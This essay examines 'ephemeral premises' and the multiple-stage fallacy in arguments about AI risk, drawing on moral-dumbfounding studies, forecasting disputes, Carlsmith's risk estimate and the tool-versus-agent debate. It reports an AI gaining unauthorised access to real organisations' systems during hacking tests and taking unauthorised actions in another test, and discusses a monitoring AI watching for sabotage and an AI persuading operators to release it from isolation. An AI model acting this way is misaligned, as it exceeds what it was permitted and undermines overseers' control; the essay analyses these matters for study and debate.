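# Ephemeral premises in arguments about AI safety

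## What is an ephemeral premise?

An ephemeral premise is an assumption that a person makes up to dismiss an unwelcome claim and then forgets. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher who has argued for two decades that very capable artificial intelligence could be a catastrophe for humanity. He described the habit in June 2016 on Arbital, a website of short explanatory articles that he helped found. Many of Arbital's pages dealt with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, and a smaller group, including this one, dealt with bad habits of reasoning.

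Arguments about AI safety rely on assumptions more than most arguments do, because many of them concern systems that don't exist yet. Whether such a system would be dangerous depends on what it could do and what it would aim at, so anyone can deny the danger by assuming something about either. The assumption may be reasonable, but it becomes a problem when the person who made it doesn't stick to it.

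### A paragraph on Arbital

In *Emphemeral premises* [sic], Yudkowsky (2016) describes someone who meets a claim X that doesn't fit with what they already think, and answers "not-X, because Y". Perhaps a week later X comes up again, and the same person answers "not-X, because Z". They have written down neither Y nor Z, so there is no list on which the two could be compared, and they may give another listener a third assumption. Yudkowsky likens such a premise to a parry in "short-term combat", and contrasts it with the well-defended materials that go into something meant to last.

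In an argument of the form "not-X because Y", Y may be reasonable on its own. Someone who says that the river can't flood the house because the levee is sound should pay attention when the engineers publish their inspection. If they have forgotten that premise by then, they will overlook the inspection and go on feeling safe. The index of fallacies on Arbital recommends writing Y down, since it has become "an important load-bearing assumption in your worldview". A premise is load-bearing if the conclusion no longer follows without it.

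Yudkowsky calls the habit a "purported" fallacy and cites no cases or experiments. The word "fallacy" adds little evidence, because on Arbital it means a way of thinking that someone asserts leads people easily into error, and using the label makes that assertion. His paragraph is therefore a proposal about how people go wrong, and support for it has to come from elsewhere.

A companion page, Arbital's *Flag the load-bearing premises*, applies the advice to AI safety. In its example, a critic tells a researcher that a safety scheme has a horrible flaw because X will go wrong, and the researcher replies that X will be fine because of Y and Z. The page recommends that the researcher mark Y and Z as important propositions that may need their own debate, especially if many people doubt them. Suppose the scheme is to keep a powerful AI on an isolated computer, and the critic objects that the AI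 could talk its operators into letting it out. If the researcher replies that the operators will have training, the safety of the whole scheme depends on that premise, so it deserves more scrutiny than a passing remark usually gets. The person making up assumptions here works on safety, so this mistake is not limited to sceptics about AI risk.

One reader thought this was a fair thing for perfectionists to ask of pragmatists, and suggested that perfectionists, in return, should mention the obvious, imperfect fix and explain why it won't work. If they don't, other people will assume they never noticed it, or will build on it in good faith. Perfectionists could also be wrong about the fix, and nobody can correct them if they never mention it. The trade seems reasonable, since "that hack would never work" is also an assumption and is just as easy to forget.

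### Friendly AI, both needless and impossible

The clearest worked example is older than the term. It comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Logical Rudeness* (2010) and, he writes, from an actual conversation. The other person intended to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. The letters change their roles slightly, since X is now the position under defence:

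- X: it is all right to say that one will build AGI in five years and yet put no effort into "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name at the time for AI that reliably acts for people's good.
- Y: all AIs are automatically ethical.
- Z: Friendly AI is clearly too hard, since the Singularity Institute, the research group where Yudkowsky worked, hasn't solved it yet.

When Yudkowsky made headway against Y, the other person said Y didn't matter because Z supported X anyway. When Yudkowsky made headway against Z, the other person went back to defending X with Y.

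Y and Z seem inconsistent when written side by side. If every AI is automatically ethical (Y), then building a Friendly AI takes no more work than building any AI, which this speaker expected to do within five years, so it can't also be too hard (Z). A defender could answer that Z is only a fallback in case Y is false, which is a legitimate way to argue. But in that case, AIs are not automatically ethical, nobody knows how to make them so, and the speaker means to build one anyway. That is closer to an argument against the project than for it. Getting from Z back to X requires a further premise, something like "it is acceptable to build a thing one has no idea how to make safe", which the speaker never had to state because the conversation moved on.

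In 2010, Yudkowsky criticized the switch as a kind of bad manners. He thought it might break no rule of logic and still ruin the discussion, because the person switching never admits that an objection succeeded. He also described a separate failure, the "non-true rejection", in which someone gives a reason that isn't their most important one, so refuting it doesn't change their position. For example, an AI builder might say "all AIs are automatically ethical" when their main reason for building is that a rival will get there first. He recommended starting with the reason whose refutation would seriously weaken one's view.

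Forgetting a premise between conversations differs from both, mainly in who can notice. When a person swaps Y for Z and back again within an hour, the listener can object. After a week, and perhaps with a new listener, the only person who has heard both Y and Z is the one who has forgotten Y. So the 2016 advice is to keep a written list, whereas in 2010 Yudkowsky had asked for a visible concession. The list does little against the non-true rejection, because someone can write down Y in good faith and keep it for years without ever having relied on it.

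### Do people argue this way?

Some readers who commented on *Logical Rudeness* thought they had seen ephemeral premises. One described explaining something to people who seemed to agree, but who then said or did something that contradicted it, having returned to their old position without realising. Another had found that people do change their views over time, and had once or twice heard someone earnestly argue for a view that person had resisted two months earlier. These anecdotes come from people already interested in the subject, and they support different conclusions.

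The nearest experimental work concerns moral dumbfounding, in which a person keeps to a moral verdict after running out of reasons for it. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy named the phenomenon in *Moral dumbfounding* (2000). They interviewed people about stories meant to shock in which nobody is harmed. In the best known, a brother and sister on holiday sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In another, a woman who works in a pathology lab cooks and eats flesh from a body donated for research. The researchers also asked participants to drink juice that a sterilised cockroach had been in, and to sell their soul for two dollars on a form that stated it was not a contract. As a control, participants discussed whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, a dilemma that people can usually reason about. According to the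 lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, from a university course in moral psychology, the interviewer asked for a verdict, noted any argument for it, argued against the participant's position, and then handed over a questionnaire about confusion, irritation and confidence.

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) report that the share of participants who thought what the siblings did was OK rose from 20% to 32% after they heard counter-arguments, leaving 68% who still would not accept it. Twenty-three people said they could not explain their view of the incest story, compared with two for the Heinz story. Haidt's later description of the interviews sounds like a faster version of the Arbital pattern. People bring up inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They say that the siblings will suffer emotionally, though the story rules it out. Eventually many say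 they just know that it's wrong. They have moved from reason Y to reason Z to no reason at all, while keeping the same verdict. Royzman and colleagues list "a tendency to drop arguments" among the commonly cited signs of moral dumbfounding, but the 68% counts only the people who kept their verdict and doesn't show how often people dropped reasons, which is the rate we would want here.

McHugh (2018) points out in the thesis *"It's wrong but I can't explain why!"* that the original study also had a final sample of only 30, never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and set no fixed measure of who counted as dumbfounded. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) moved from interviews to a computer task and found that 20% of a college sample and 16% of an online sample were dumbfounded. Including people whose only reason was a declaration such as "it's just wrong"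 raised the rates to 32% and 24%.

Royzman and colleagues doubt that there is much to explain. They asked 24 students how believable they found the story. The students mostly accepted that the siblings would keep their secret, but across the studies participants tended not to believe that the act was harmless. On this reading, the person who says "they'll get hurt" has given their actual reason. The interviewer then rules that reason out, and the participant politely stops mentioning it and looks for another. In a stricter test, the team looked for people who had no such reasons and found 14. Three of them condemned the siblings, and one of those three did so in the "stubborn and puzzled" way that the definition requires. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, add that people may condemn an act for the risk it ran, as they condemn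 a drunk driver who gets home safely. Among 238 participants, the more likely someone thought harm had been, the more wrong they judged the act, with a correlation of 0.64 for a version of the story about first cousins and 0.42 for the cannibalism story.

*Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the screening rules used by Royzman's team had a false exclusion rate of 50%, and that some dumbfounding remains under rules with a rate below 10%. The lecture notes also object that Royzman's team left out the Heinz comparison, so their work could not show whether people run out of reasons more often on some questions than on others. Dumbfounding probably does happen, but in closer to one person in five than two in three.

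The critics' result matters as much as the original one for ephemeral premises, because someone who drops Y may still believe it and have stopped saying it only because the conversation became awkward. People can also give a series of poor reasons when they have a larger one that is hard to put into words. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, asked people in Madagascar why incest brings calamity, and got many answers, none of which satisfied even the people who gave them. The two anthropologists suspect that the question involves the whole order of kinship, which nobody can defend in a sentence. Someone who raises one quick objection to AI risk and then another may likewise be drawing on a general distrust of prophecies of doom. That distrust might even be sound, and it would help if they stated it.

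An older experiment comes closer to the harm Yudkowsky has in mind. As Royzman and colleagues recount it, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave people hypothetical cases suggesting that a taste for risk makes firefighters better, or worse, and then told them the evidence was worthless. The retraction had only a minimal effect on their later judgments. People kept the belief after losing its premise, as one would expect of someone who never wrote down what the belief rested on.

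None of this shows how people argue about AI. Each dumbfounding interview takes place in one sitting, with one interviewer who hears every reason, so it can't be used to detect whether someone forgets a premise from one week to the next. The interviews also concern moral verdicts on stories whose facts the experimenters stipulate, while "all AIs are automatically ethical" is a claim about the world that could turn out true or false. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues expect dumbfounding outside morality too, wherever people have learned to sort things by habit without discussing why. They add that people are generally good enough at finding rationalisations to avoid being dumbfounded at all, and a debater who always had a new Z ready would look like that. Direct evidence would require records of what the same people said about the same claim on different occasions, and of what they remembered saying.

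### Several good reasons, or a change of mind

Someone who treats each new reason for rejecting X as proof of bad faith will often be wrong. A person may have two good reasons and mention whichever suits the company, since nobody lists all their reasons in every conversation. Or they may have learned since the last conversation that Y was false and found Z while reading about it, which is how thinking is supposed to work.

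It is a mistake to drop a premise without either conceding it or checking whether it still holds, but giving different reasons on different days is harmless. In the Friendly AI conversation, Yudkowsky was bothered that the other person switched premises without conceding anything. He admits that he also parries, and says he tries to be open about withdrawing a claim when he has to.

A concession should also cost something. Suppose that Y and Z are independent, that each has a 60% chance of being true, and that either alone would be enough to sink X. The chance that at least one of them holds is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. If Y then turns out false, only Z is left and the figure drops to 60%. Someone with two independent reasons can therefore lose one and reasonably go on doubting X, but they should doubt it noticeably less. If their confidence doesn't move at all, Y was probably never holding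 anything up. (Where the conclusion needs Y and Z together the sums run the other way, and they invite what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, making a claim look improbable by splitting it into many stages.)

A fair way to check is to ask the person a week later whether they still think Y. "Yes, and Z as well" is a fine answer if the two are compatible, and so is "no, I was wrong about that" if they go on to ask what else they had based on Y. A blank look is a bad sign. Asking in public can backfire. One reader of *Logical Rudeness* had won many arguments by gradually reducing an opponent's position to nothing, and found that demanding an admission of defeat at that point undid the progress. Keeping a private list avoids this problem because nobody has to admit anything in front of others.

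Even a proven case of the habit would not show whether X is true, since people often dismiss false claims for silly reasons. Arbital's index also has an entry for "Bulverism", which means explaining what has gone wrong in people's minds before showing that they are mistaken, and the site forbade it.

### Premises that the world overtakes

A premise can also be short-lived because the AI it describes changes. Suppose someone says in good faith that AI is no danger because current systems only answer questions and cannot act by themselves. They write this reason down, give it to everyone, and find that it is true when they check it. Some years later, developers release systems that do act by themselves. The argument then fails, even though the person has forgotten nothing and has been consistent throughout. This is a premise about present AI, and keeping it on a list is not enough to guard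 against its failure. It also needs a date, and someone has to check later whether it is still true.

Yudkowsky's paragraph mentions neither AI nor technical change. In his sense, a premise is ephemeral only because the person who used it forgets it. The two failures can still occur in the same argument, since nobody goes back to check an assumption they have forgotten making.

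## Can asking people to list their premises mislead as well?

A written list of premises stops people forgetting what their view rests on, but it can also mislead. An opponent can ask for everything that would have to be true, put a modest probability on each item, multiply the probabilities, and conclude that the claim is very unlikely. This is the multiple-stage fallacy. Yudkowsky paired his advice on ephemeral premises with a warning about it, since anyone who demands enough premises can make almost any claim sound improbable.

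### Six stages of doom

The standard example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver, the statistician behind the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, listed six stages that Trump would have to pass, from the crowded early race to a possible fight at the party convention. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and six halves multiply to 1/64, or a little under 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. With two left at 50% each, Silver's method implied a 25% chance, while prediction markets, in which people bet on the outcome, implied 75%.

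Unlikely things happen, so Trump's success doesn't show that 2% was a bad estimate in August, and Arbital allows for this. The 25% is harder to excuse, because by March everyone had seen how strong a candidate Trump was.

Silver's own explanation was different. Most FiveThirtyEight forecasts came from statistical models, but the early Trump figures were educated guesses, or "subjective odds", as Silver put it in a post-mortem that The Advocate quotes. Fortune (2016) reports that the guess had risen only to 12 or 13% by early January. In another extract, in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) on the discussion site MetaFilter, Silver says that 2% or 5% was too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. Six stages at 70% each would have given about 12%, more than seven times the result at 50% each, so the answer depends heavily on guesses about the stages.

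### Where the numbers go wrong

The multiplication itself is sound. The chain rule of probability says that

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where P(B | A) is a conditional probability, the chance of B given that A has happened. The rule is a theorem and holds for any number of stages. The trouble comes from the numbers people put into it, and from treating stages as necessary when they aren't.

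The most serious error on Arbital's list is using the plain chance of C instead of the chance of C given A and B. For example, a jar might hold jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with each colour equally likely. The chance of drawing 100 blue beans is 1/3, because if the first bean is blue, the other 99 must be too. Using the plain 1/3 chance for every bean would mean multiplying 1/3 by itself 100 times, which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸.

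Trump's stages are less closely linked, but the same effect appears with some invented numbers. Suppose that in August 2015 there was a 20% chance that Trump's support was unusually solid. If it was, he had a 92% chance of passing each stage, and if it wasn't, 40%. Any single stage then has a chance of about 50% (0.2 × 0.92 + 0.8 × 0.4), which matches Silver's figure. But the chance of passing all six is 0.2 × 0.92⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶, or about 12%, and after four successes the chance of passing the last two is 76%. So a forecaster could have given each stage on its own a 50% chance and still ended up close to both Silver's corrected figure and the markets.

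Silver knew about conditional probability. Arbital's explanation is that people update too little on a success they only imagine. In the invented example, four wins should raise the chance of solid support from 20% to 87%, but it is hard to feel that much surprise at wins that haven't happened.

The outcome may also come about in more than one way. Trump won enough delegates before the convention, so the fight that Silver had listed as the last stage never took place.

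People also tend to choose probabilities near the middle. To reach the markets' 75%, a forecaster would have needed to give about an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of winning at the convention. Without a market to cite, a forecaster who said 90% would have sounded rash, especially to readers who had learned that people are usually overconfident. Someone who avoids high probabilities will get a lower answer with every stage they add, so a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more.

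### Two lists for the same scheme

Listing premises can mislead either side of an argument about AI safety. Suppose a company has one AI write its software and a second AI watch for sabotage. A critic asks a supporter of the scheme what must be true for it to be safe, and the supporter lists five premises: the second AI recognises sabotage, the first can't fool it, staff respond to its alarms, they respond in time, and nobody switches it off to save money. If each premise is given a probability of 0.8, multiplying them gives 0.33.

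The supporter then asks what has to be true for the scheme to be unsafe. The critic needs six premises: the writer has a goal its developers didn't intend, sabotage would serve that goal, the writer is capable of it, tests before release don't reveal the problem, the watcher misses it too, and nobody repairs the damage in time. Giving each a probability of 0.8 and multiplying them yields 0.26.

The scheme is either safe or unsafe, so the two probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.59. The missing 0.41 covers cases neither list describes. For example, if the watcher is useless but the writer never attempts sabotage, both the supporter's list and the critic's fail, yet the scheme is safe. Even if every 0.8 is correct, each product is only a minimum, so the chance that the scheme is safe could be anywhere from 33% to 74%. Anyone who mistakes a product for the full probability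 will side with whoever asked the other person for a list. Arbital notes that, in general, the denial of a claim has load-bearing premises too.

### Carlsmith's six premises

A well-known estimate of AI risk has this structure. It comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He multiplied six conditional probabilities and got about a 5% chance that AI systems seeking power against their makers' intentions will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

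Carlsmith cited the objection. The report includes a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gives about 5%. It describes the estimate as a lower bound, since catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false, and says that low and high inputs give answers from roughly 1% to 40%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall figure to more than 10%. Treating the first two premises as certain would have raised the original product only to just under 10%, so Carlsmith probably changed the estimates for later premises too.

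Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, thought Carlsmith's estimate of 5% was still far too low. Soares argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) that anyone trying to look reasonably uncertain will stay near 50% on each premise, which pulls the answer towards 1 in 2ⁿ for n premises. That is about 1.5% for six premises and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. The three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument also gives 5%, but it isn't an independent check on whether the number of premises affects the answer, because Carlsmith deliberately made the two versions agree.

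The company Good Judgment provided a better check by asking superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, about the premises. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives their figures, shown here beside the other two sets. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
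|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build very capable AI that plans and understands power | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
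| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Product | about 5% | about 69% | about 0.2% |

The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of their median answers. The fallacy would produce a gap in this direction, but medians from a group need not multiply to the group's median conclusion. Soares also got a lower figure with more premises, though the difference was smaller, with 77% for three premises and 69% for six. But all three columns have six premises, and their products range from 0.2% to 69%. Most of that gap must come from how the forecasters judged the premises, so we can't tell who is right by pointing to the fallacy. Soares also thought much of the disagreement was about AI itself.

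As a remedy, Soares suggested listing the premises for survival as well as for catastrophe. In one illustration, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which gives it a 22.5% chance. Carlsmith found this helpful but replied that people might survive without meeting all three conditions. This objection is fair and also applies to lists of premises for catastrophe.

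### In defence of stages

Yudkowsky advises against ever using the method. In the Facebook post that gave the fallacy its present name, he called a staged estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that someone frozen after death could one day be revived.

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that the estimates had always been conditional, as a footnote said. Other routes to revival seemed much less likely than the main one, and Kaufman put physical revival without a computer simulation at under 0.1%. Kaufman also denied that the scepticism was motivated reasoning. Kaufman wanted cryonics to work, had set a threshold before doing the sums, and would have signed up if the result had exceeded it. Kaufman did admit that the various "other" categories in the first version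 mistakenly added up to a 75% chance of failure, which a later version corrected.

A reader defended part of Yudkowsky's criticism. Kaufman's figures gave about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. The reader argued that if they did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a big industry, and that would change nearly all the later estimates. Kaufman accepted that such updates are hard to make, and that this is a reason to trust staged predictions less.

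Kaufman's best evidence was the conversion funnel. Businesses predict how many people who see an advertisement will buy by estimating the share who get through each step and multiplying, and Kaufman says this does much better than guessing the final figure. But a firm can calculate each conditional probability from its data, for example by counting how many of the people who reached the payment page paid, whereas nobody can count how many civilisations that built power-seeking AI lost control of it. Another reader recalled that the best forecasters in a large prediction tournament used stages all the time, which suggests that practice can help even without such counts. Kaufman asked for more examples of success and failure before anyone called the method a fallacy, and two disputed cases are indeed weak support for a ban.

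Some claims do require many separate things to happen. In reply to Soares, Carlsmith gave the example of being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone who doesn't multiply the probabilities of these events will overestimate the danger. Carlsmith thinks a good breakdown shows as many separate requirements as the claim has. If one cause, such as Trump being an effective campaigner, would make several stages succeed together, that cause should be its own premise.

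### Too many routes to disaster

Adding alternative routes can inflate a probability just as adding stages shrinks it. If any one of six routes is enough to cause disaster, and someone gives each a 50% chance of doing so if the earlier ones fail, the total is 63/64, or about 98%. People rarely do this calculation openly. They more often say that AI could go wrong in a great many ways and leave the listener to feel that disaster is nearly certain.

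A recent dispute shows at least the risk of both errors. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, used five stages to estimate a 2.6% chance of extinction from misaligned AI. The blogger knew about the fallacy and said each estimate was conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that saying so isn't enough, and used the same method to reach a high estimate. If humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, and 99% feels reasonable for any given year, the chance of extinction is 63%. Harms meant this as a warning against the method, but someone could just as easily use the calculation to spread alarm.

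Harms also named routes that the five stages leave out, including people using an obedient AI to do something horrific. The blogger had separately given misuse an 8% chance, three times the product of the five stages' probabilities. A missing route can matter a great deal, but a list of missing routes is of little use until someone estimates how much each one adds to those already counted.

### "But AI is different"

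In 2026 critics accused people who worry about AI of also inventing premises on demand. When someone points out that slaves could revolt yet rarely took over, the reply is that slaves had human goals and limited power, while a superintelligence would be stronger and more alien. When someone says that neither humans nor chimpanzees single-mindedly maximise anything, the reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system would find ways to do so. The critics objected that people who worry about AI reject every reassuring comparison because AI is different, but the difference they cite changes with the comparison.

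By the standard for ephemeral premises, the accusation is only partly right. The answers are compatible with each other, and the critics don't show that anyone gave one and later forgot it. They argue that all the answers rest on one premise, that some future system will be capable enough to invalidate any comparison, but someone who relies on the same premise every time has hardly forgotten it. The more serious problem is that no observation could count against that premise while nobody says how capable the system is or how it would get round the obstacle. Unlike "It would find a way", the answer "Electricity didn't replace human thinking, but AI could, because it does the thinking itself" gives a mechanism that people can examine.

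The accusation is stronger against anyone who uses comparisons selectively. Some writers argue that humans should fear smarter machines because chimpanzees are now at the mercy of smarter humans. Carlsmith calls this suggestive but far from airtight, partly because chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved, while people will shape the AI they build. Someone drops a premise between arguments if they rely on the chimpanzee comparison and then reject every historical comparison because AI is unprecedented. Critics can make the same mistake by comparing AI to electricity when discussing jobs and to a chess program when discussing its goals.

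It would be unfair, though, to treat each difference as an independent stage and multiply their probabilities. A very capable system would make many of the differences real at once, so if one became real, the others would be more likely to as well.

### A fair list

A list meant only to keep people from forgetting their premises doesn't need probabilities. It should say which premises the conclusion depends on and which only add support, and the other side should write a list too. If people want a probability for the conclusion, they should also estimate it directly, and look for the reason if that estimate differs from the one calculated from the premises.

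It helps to replace the two competing stories with branches that cover every case. For the company with the two AIs, people might first estimate how likely the writer is to attempt sabotage (say 30%), then how likely an attempt is to do harm despite the watcher and the staff (say 40%). The watcher's success with ordinary bugs is a poor guide to the second figure, because an AI attempting sabotage may also be good at hiding it. The chance of harm from sabotage is then 12% and the chance of avoiding it is 88%, and these add up to 100% whatever estimates people choose. The supporter and the critic may still disagree about the 40%, but they will be estimating the same probability.

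## Which arguments about AI risk rested on facts about the AI of their day?

Many arguments against worrying about AI rest on premises that can go out of date. They have the form "today's systems lack property P, so AI is not dangerous", where P might be an internet connection or the ability to act without a person's approval. If the harm in question requires P, the argument is sound for today's systems. Extending it to later systems requires another premise, which people seldom state, that those systems will lack P too.

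That premise may be good, depending on why today's systems lack P. If physics rules P out, later systems will lack it too. If developers just haven't managed to add P yet, and customers would pay for it, the premise probably won't stay true for long.

### The machines of 1950

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing discussed people who accepted that machines could do many things but claimed that some things would always be beyond them, such as having a sense of humour, learning from experience, enjoying strawberries and cream, or doing something really new. People usually offered no support for these claims, and Turing suspected that they were generalising from the machines they knew. Someone who has seen thousands of machines, each built for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one, concludes that all machines must be like that.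 In the same way, he wrote, most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

Turing also explained why the limits might not last. He attributed many of them to small memories. Machines that could store even a thousand digits had been very rare until shortly before he wrote, but a computer at Manchester already held about 165,000 binary digits, and he expected machines with about a billion within fifty years. This is a better reply than saying that the future may be different, because it identifies the cause of the limits and gives a reason to think that cause will go away.

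Turing also quoted a more careful statement of a limit, by Douglas Hartree. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Hartree commented in 1949 that it might still be possible to build equipment that thinks for itself, but that the machines "constructed or projected at the time" did not seem to have this property. Turing agreed. Later machines can't make Hartree's statement false, because it covers only the machines of its time.

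### "Nobody would connect a dangerous AI to the internet"

In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that fifteen years earlier sceptics said nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. The sceptics expected its builders to keep it on an isolated computer and let it communicate only through trained and suspicious gatekeepers.

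The answer at the time was that people could easily isolate an AI completely, for example by burying its computers in concrete, but this would make it safe and useless. People build AI to have large effects on the world, such as curing cancer, and any channel that carries good effects can also carry bad ones. Suppose the AI may talk only to one person, Alice, who follows its instructions to build something no human could have designed. Alice will do many things she doesn't fully understand, so in practice the AI will be acting through her.

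That answer assumed that developers would at least try to isolate the AI, an idea that Yudkowsky and Soares now call "rather quaint". Companies connect their models to the internet and let them run code, because they make more money from an AI that can read a customer's email and browse the web. Smaller firms attach each new model to every tool they can. The sceptics' premise was about what people would choose to do, so it could become false without any advance in AI.

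This history comes from one side of the debate and names none of the sceptics. Some readers sympathetic to AI safety remember it differently. In their version, optimists proposed isolation as a sensible precaution, Yudkowsky argued persuasively that it wouldn't contain a superintelligence, and by the 2020s the optimists had agreed and stopped bothering with it. One of them had suggested training an AI on data that left out humans and computers, testing it in isolation, and selling only harmless products such as games. Safety researchers objected that the plan wouldn't work for the most superhuman systems, but some warmed to it months later.

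Nobody can know whether companies would have been slower to connect their models if safety researchers had campaigned for isolation. Companies would still have had a profit motive to connect them, and even a supporter of isolation thought they would probably have resisted it. But the rival account does identify a mistake. The "safe but useless" argument was about a superintelligence that people want to transform the world. It has little bearing on weaker systems, for which partial isolation might have few drawbacks and give people time to notice problems.

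The events of 2026 support that objection. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during tests of hacking skill. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in setting up the test environment, built by an outside partner, had left it connected. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other cases as serious.

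Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. The exercises were not supposed to need the internet, so isolation would have made them safer without making them less useful. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude internet access, and Claude took unauthorised actions there too. Even if the old premise had been right about what sensible people would decide, it would not have covered people who wrongly believed the AI was offline.

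### "It is just a tool"

The most careful version of this argument was a design proposal in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). In it, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell would not recommend donating to Yudkowsky's institute. One of his objections was that the institute neglected the difference between tools and agents.

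Karnofsky describes tools and agents as both starting by calculating which action would score best on some measure, given the data they have. A tool then shows the user the result and the reasoning behind it, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. Karnofsky argued that if programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the action, even in an AI far more capable than any human. He argued that such a system, unlike a dangerous agent locked in a box, would have no goals of its own and therefore no reason to trick anyone.

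Karnofsky had considered the objection that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless probably wouldn't slow down to apply the institute's theory of Friendly AI, so security measures would be needed to stop them.

He also argued that Tool AI ought to be "our default picture" of how AGI will work, partly because practically all software up to then could run as a tool and usually did. This forecast rests on a premise about the AI of the time, so later products can prove it wrong. His proposal, that developers could build tools and would be safer if they did, doesn't depend on how most software runs.

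Yudkowsky replied within months and argued that the forecast did not even describe the software of 2012. A computer reallocates its memory without anyone's approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People overlook such software because they mostly notice the programs that communicate with them. This is close to Turing's point about the English children.

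Yudkowsky argued that the phrase "explain the plan to the user" hides much of the difficulty in Karnofsky's proposal. The full reason for a chess computer's move may be a search through billions of positions. If an AI reports that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check. Programmers could have the AI choose explanations by their effect on the user's beliefs, but then the AI would already be steering a person, and the programmers would have to specify carefully which effects they wanted. Karnofsky's proposal may survive this objection, but it would have to do more than remove the step in which the AI carries out its plan.

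The writer Gwern Branwen argued that tool AIs would become agents. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives an economic reason first. If a person's checks take up a share h of the time a process needs, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. For example, if a human supervisor accounts for half of a trading program's delay, improving the program can at most double its speed. Human checks also don't always help. In chess contests between mixed teams of people and computers, the humans at first chose most of the moves. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick.

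Gwern's second reason is that acting makes a system better at thinking. An agent can choose which data to examine, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to try next. Because it can also decline to act, the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, given enough experience to learn when acting helps. This argument is about performance and doesn't show that an agent will decline to act when people would want it to. Gwern accepts that regulation or fear of disaster could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

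By 2023 people were already judging who had been right about whether advanced AI would be a tool or an agent. One reader thought both camps had been fairly wrong, because language models could do far more than the tool camp had expected but hardly acted by themselves. In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, wrote that developers were heading for agents by default and that avoiding them would take coordination. He said he would consider himself very wrong if, in five more years, the leading systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to learn as they went or to take long series of actions without people, and coordination wasn't the reason.

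Kokotajlo didn't have to wait the full five years. In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, with Claude alternating between reasoning and acting without any human turns. Claude also acts by itself outside tests. Anthropic's programming product, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" with filters to block dangerous actions that the model takes by itself. Companies wanted AIs to work this way. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another page from Yudkowsky and Soares, quotes OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, predicting in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and describes Microsoft and Google promoting agents at their 2025 conferences.

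"It is just a tool" no longer describes the leading AI products, and Gwern's forecast has been more accurate than Karnofsky's. Companies can still restrict the same models to answering questions, so Karnofsky was right that developers have this choice, but he underestimated how many would decide against it.

### What AI experts believe

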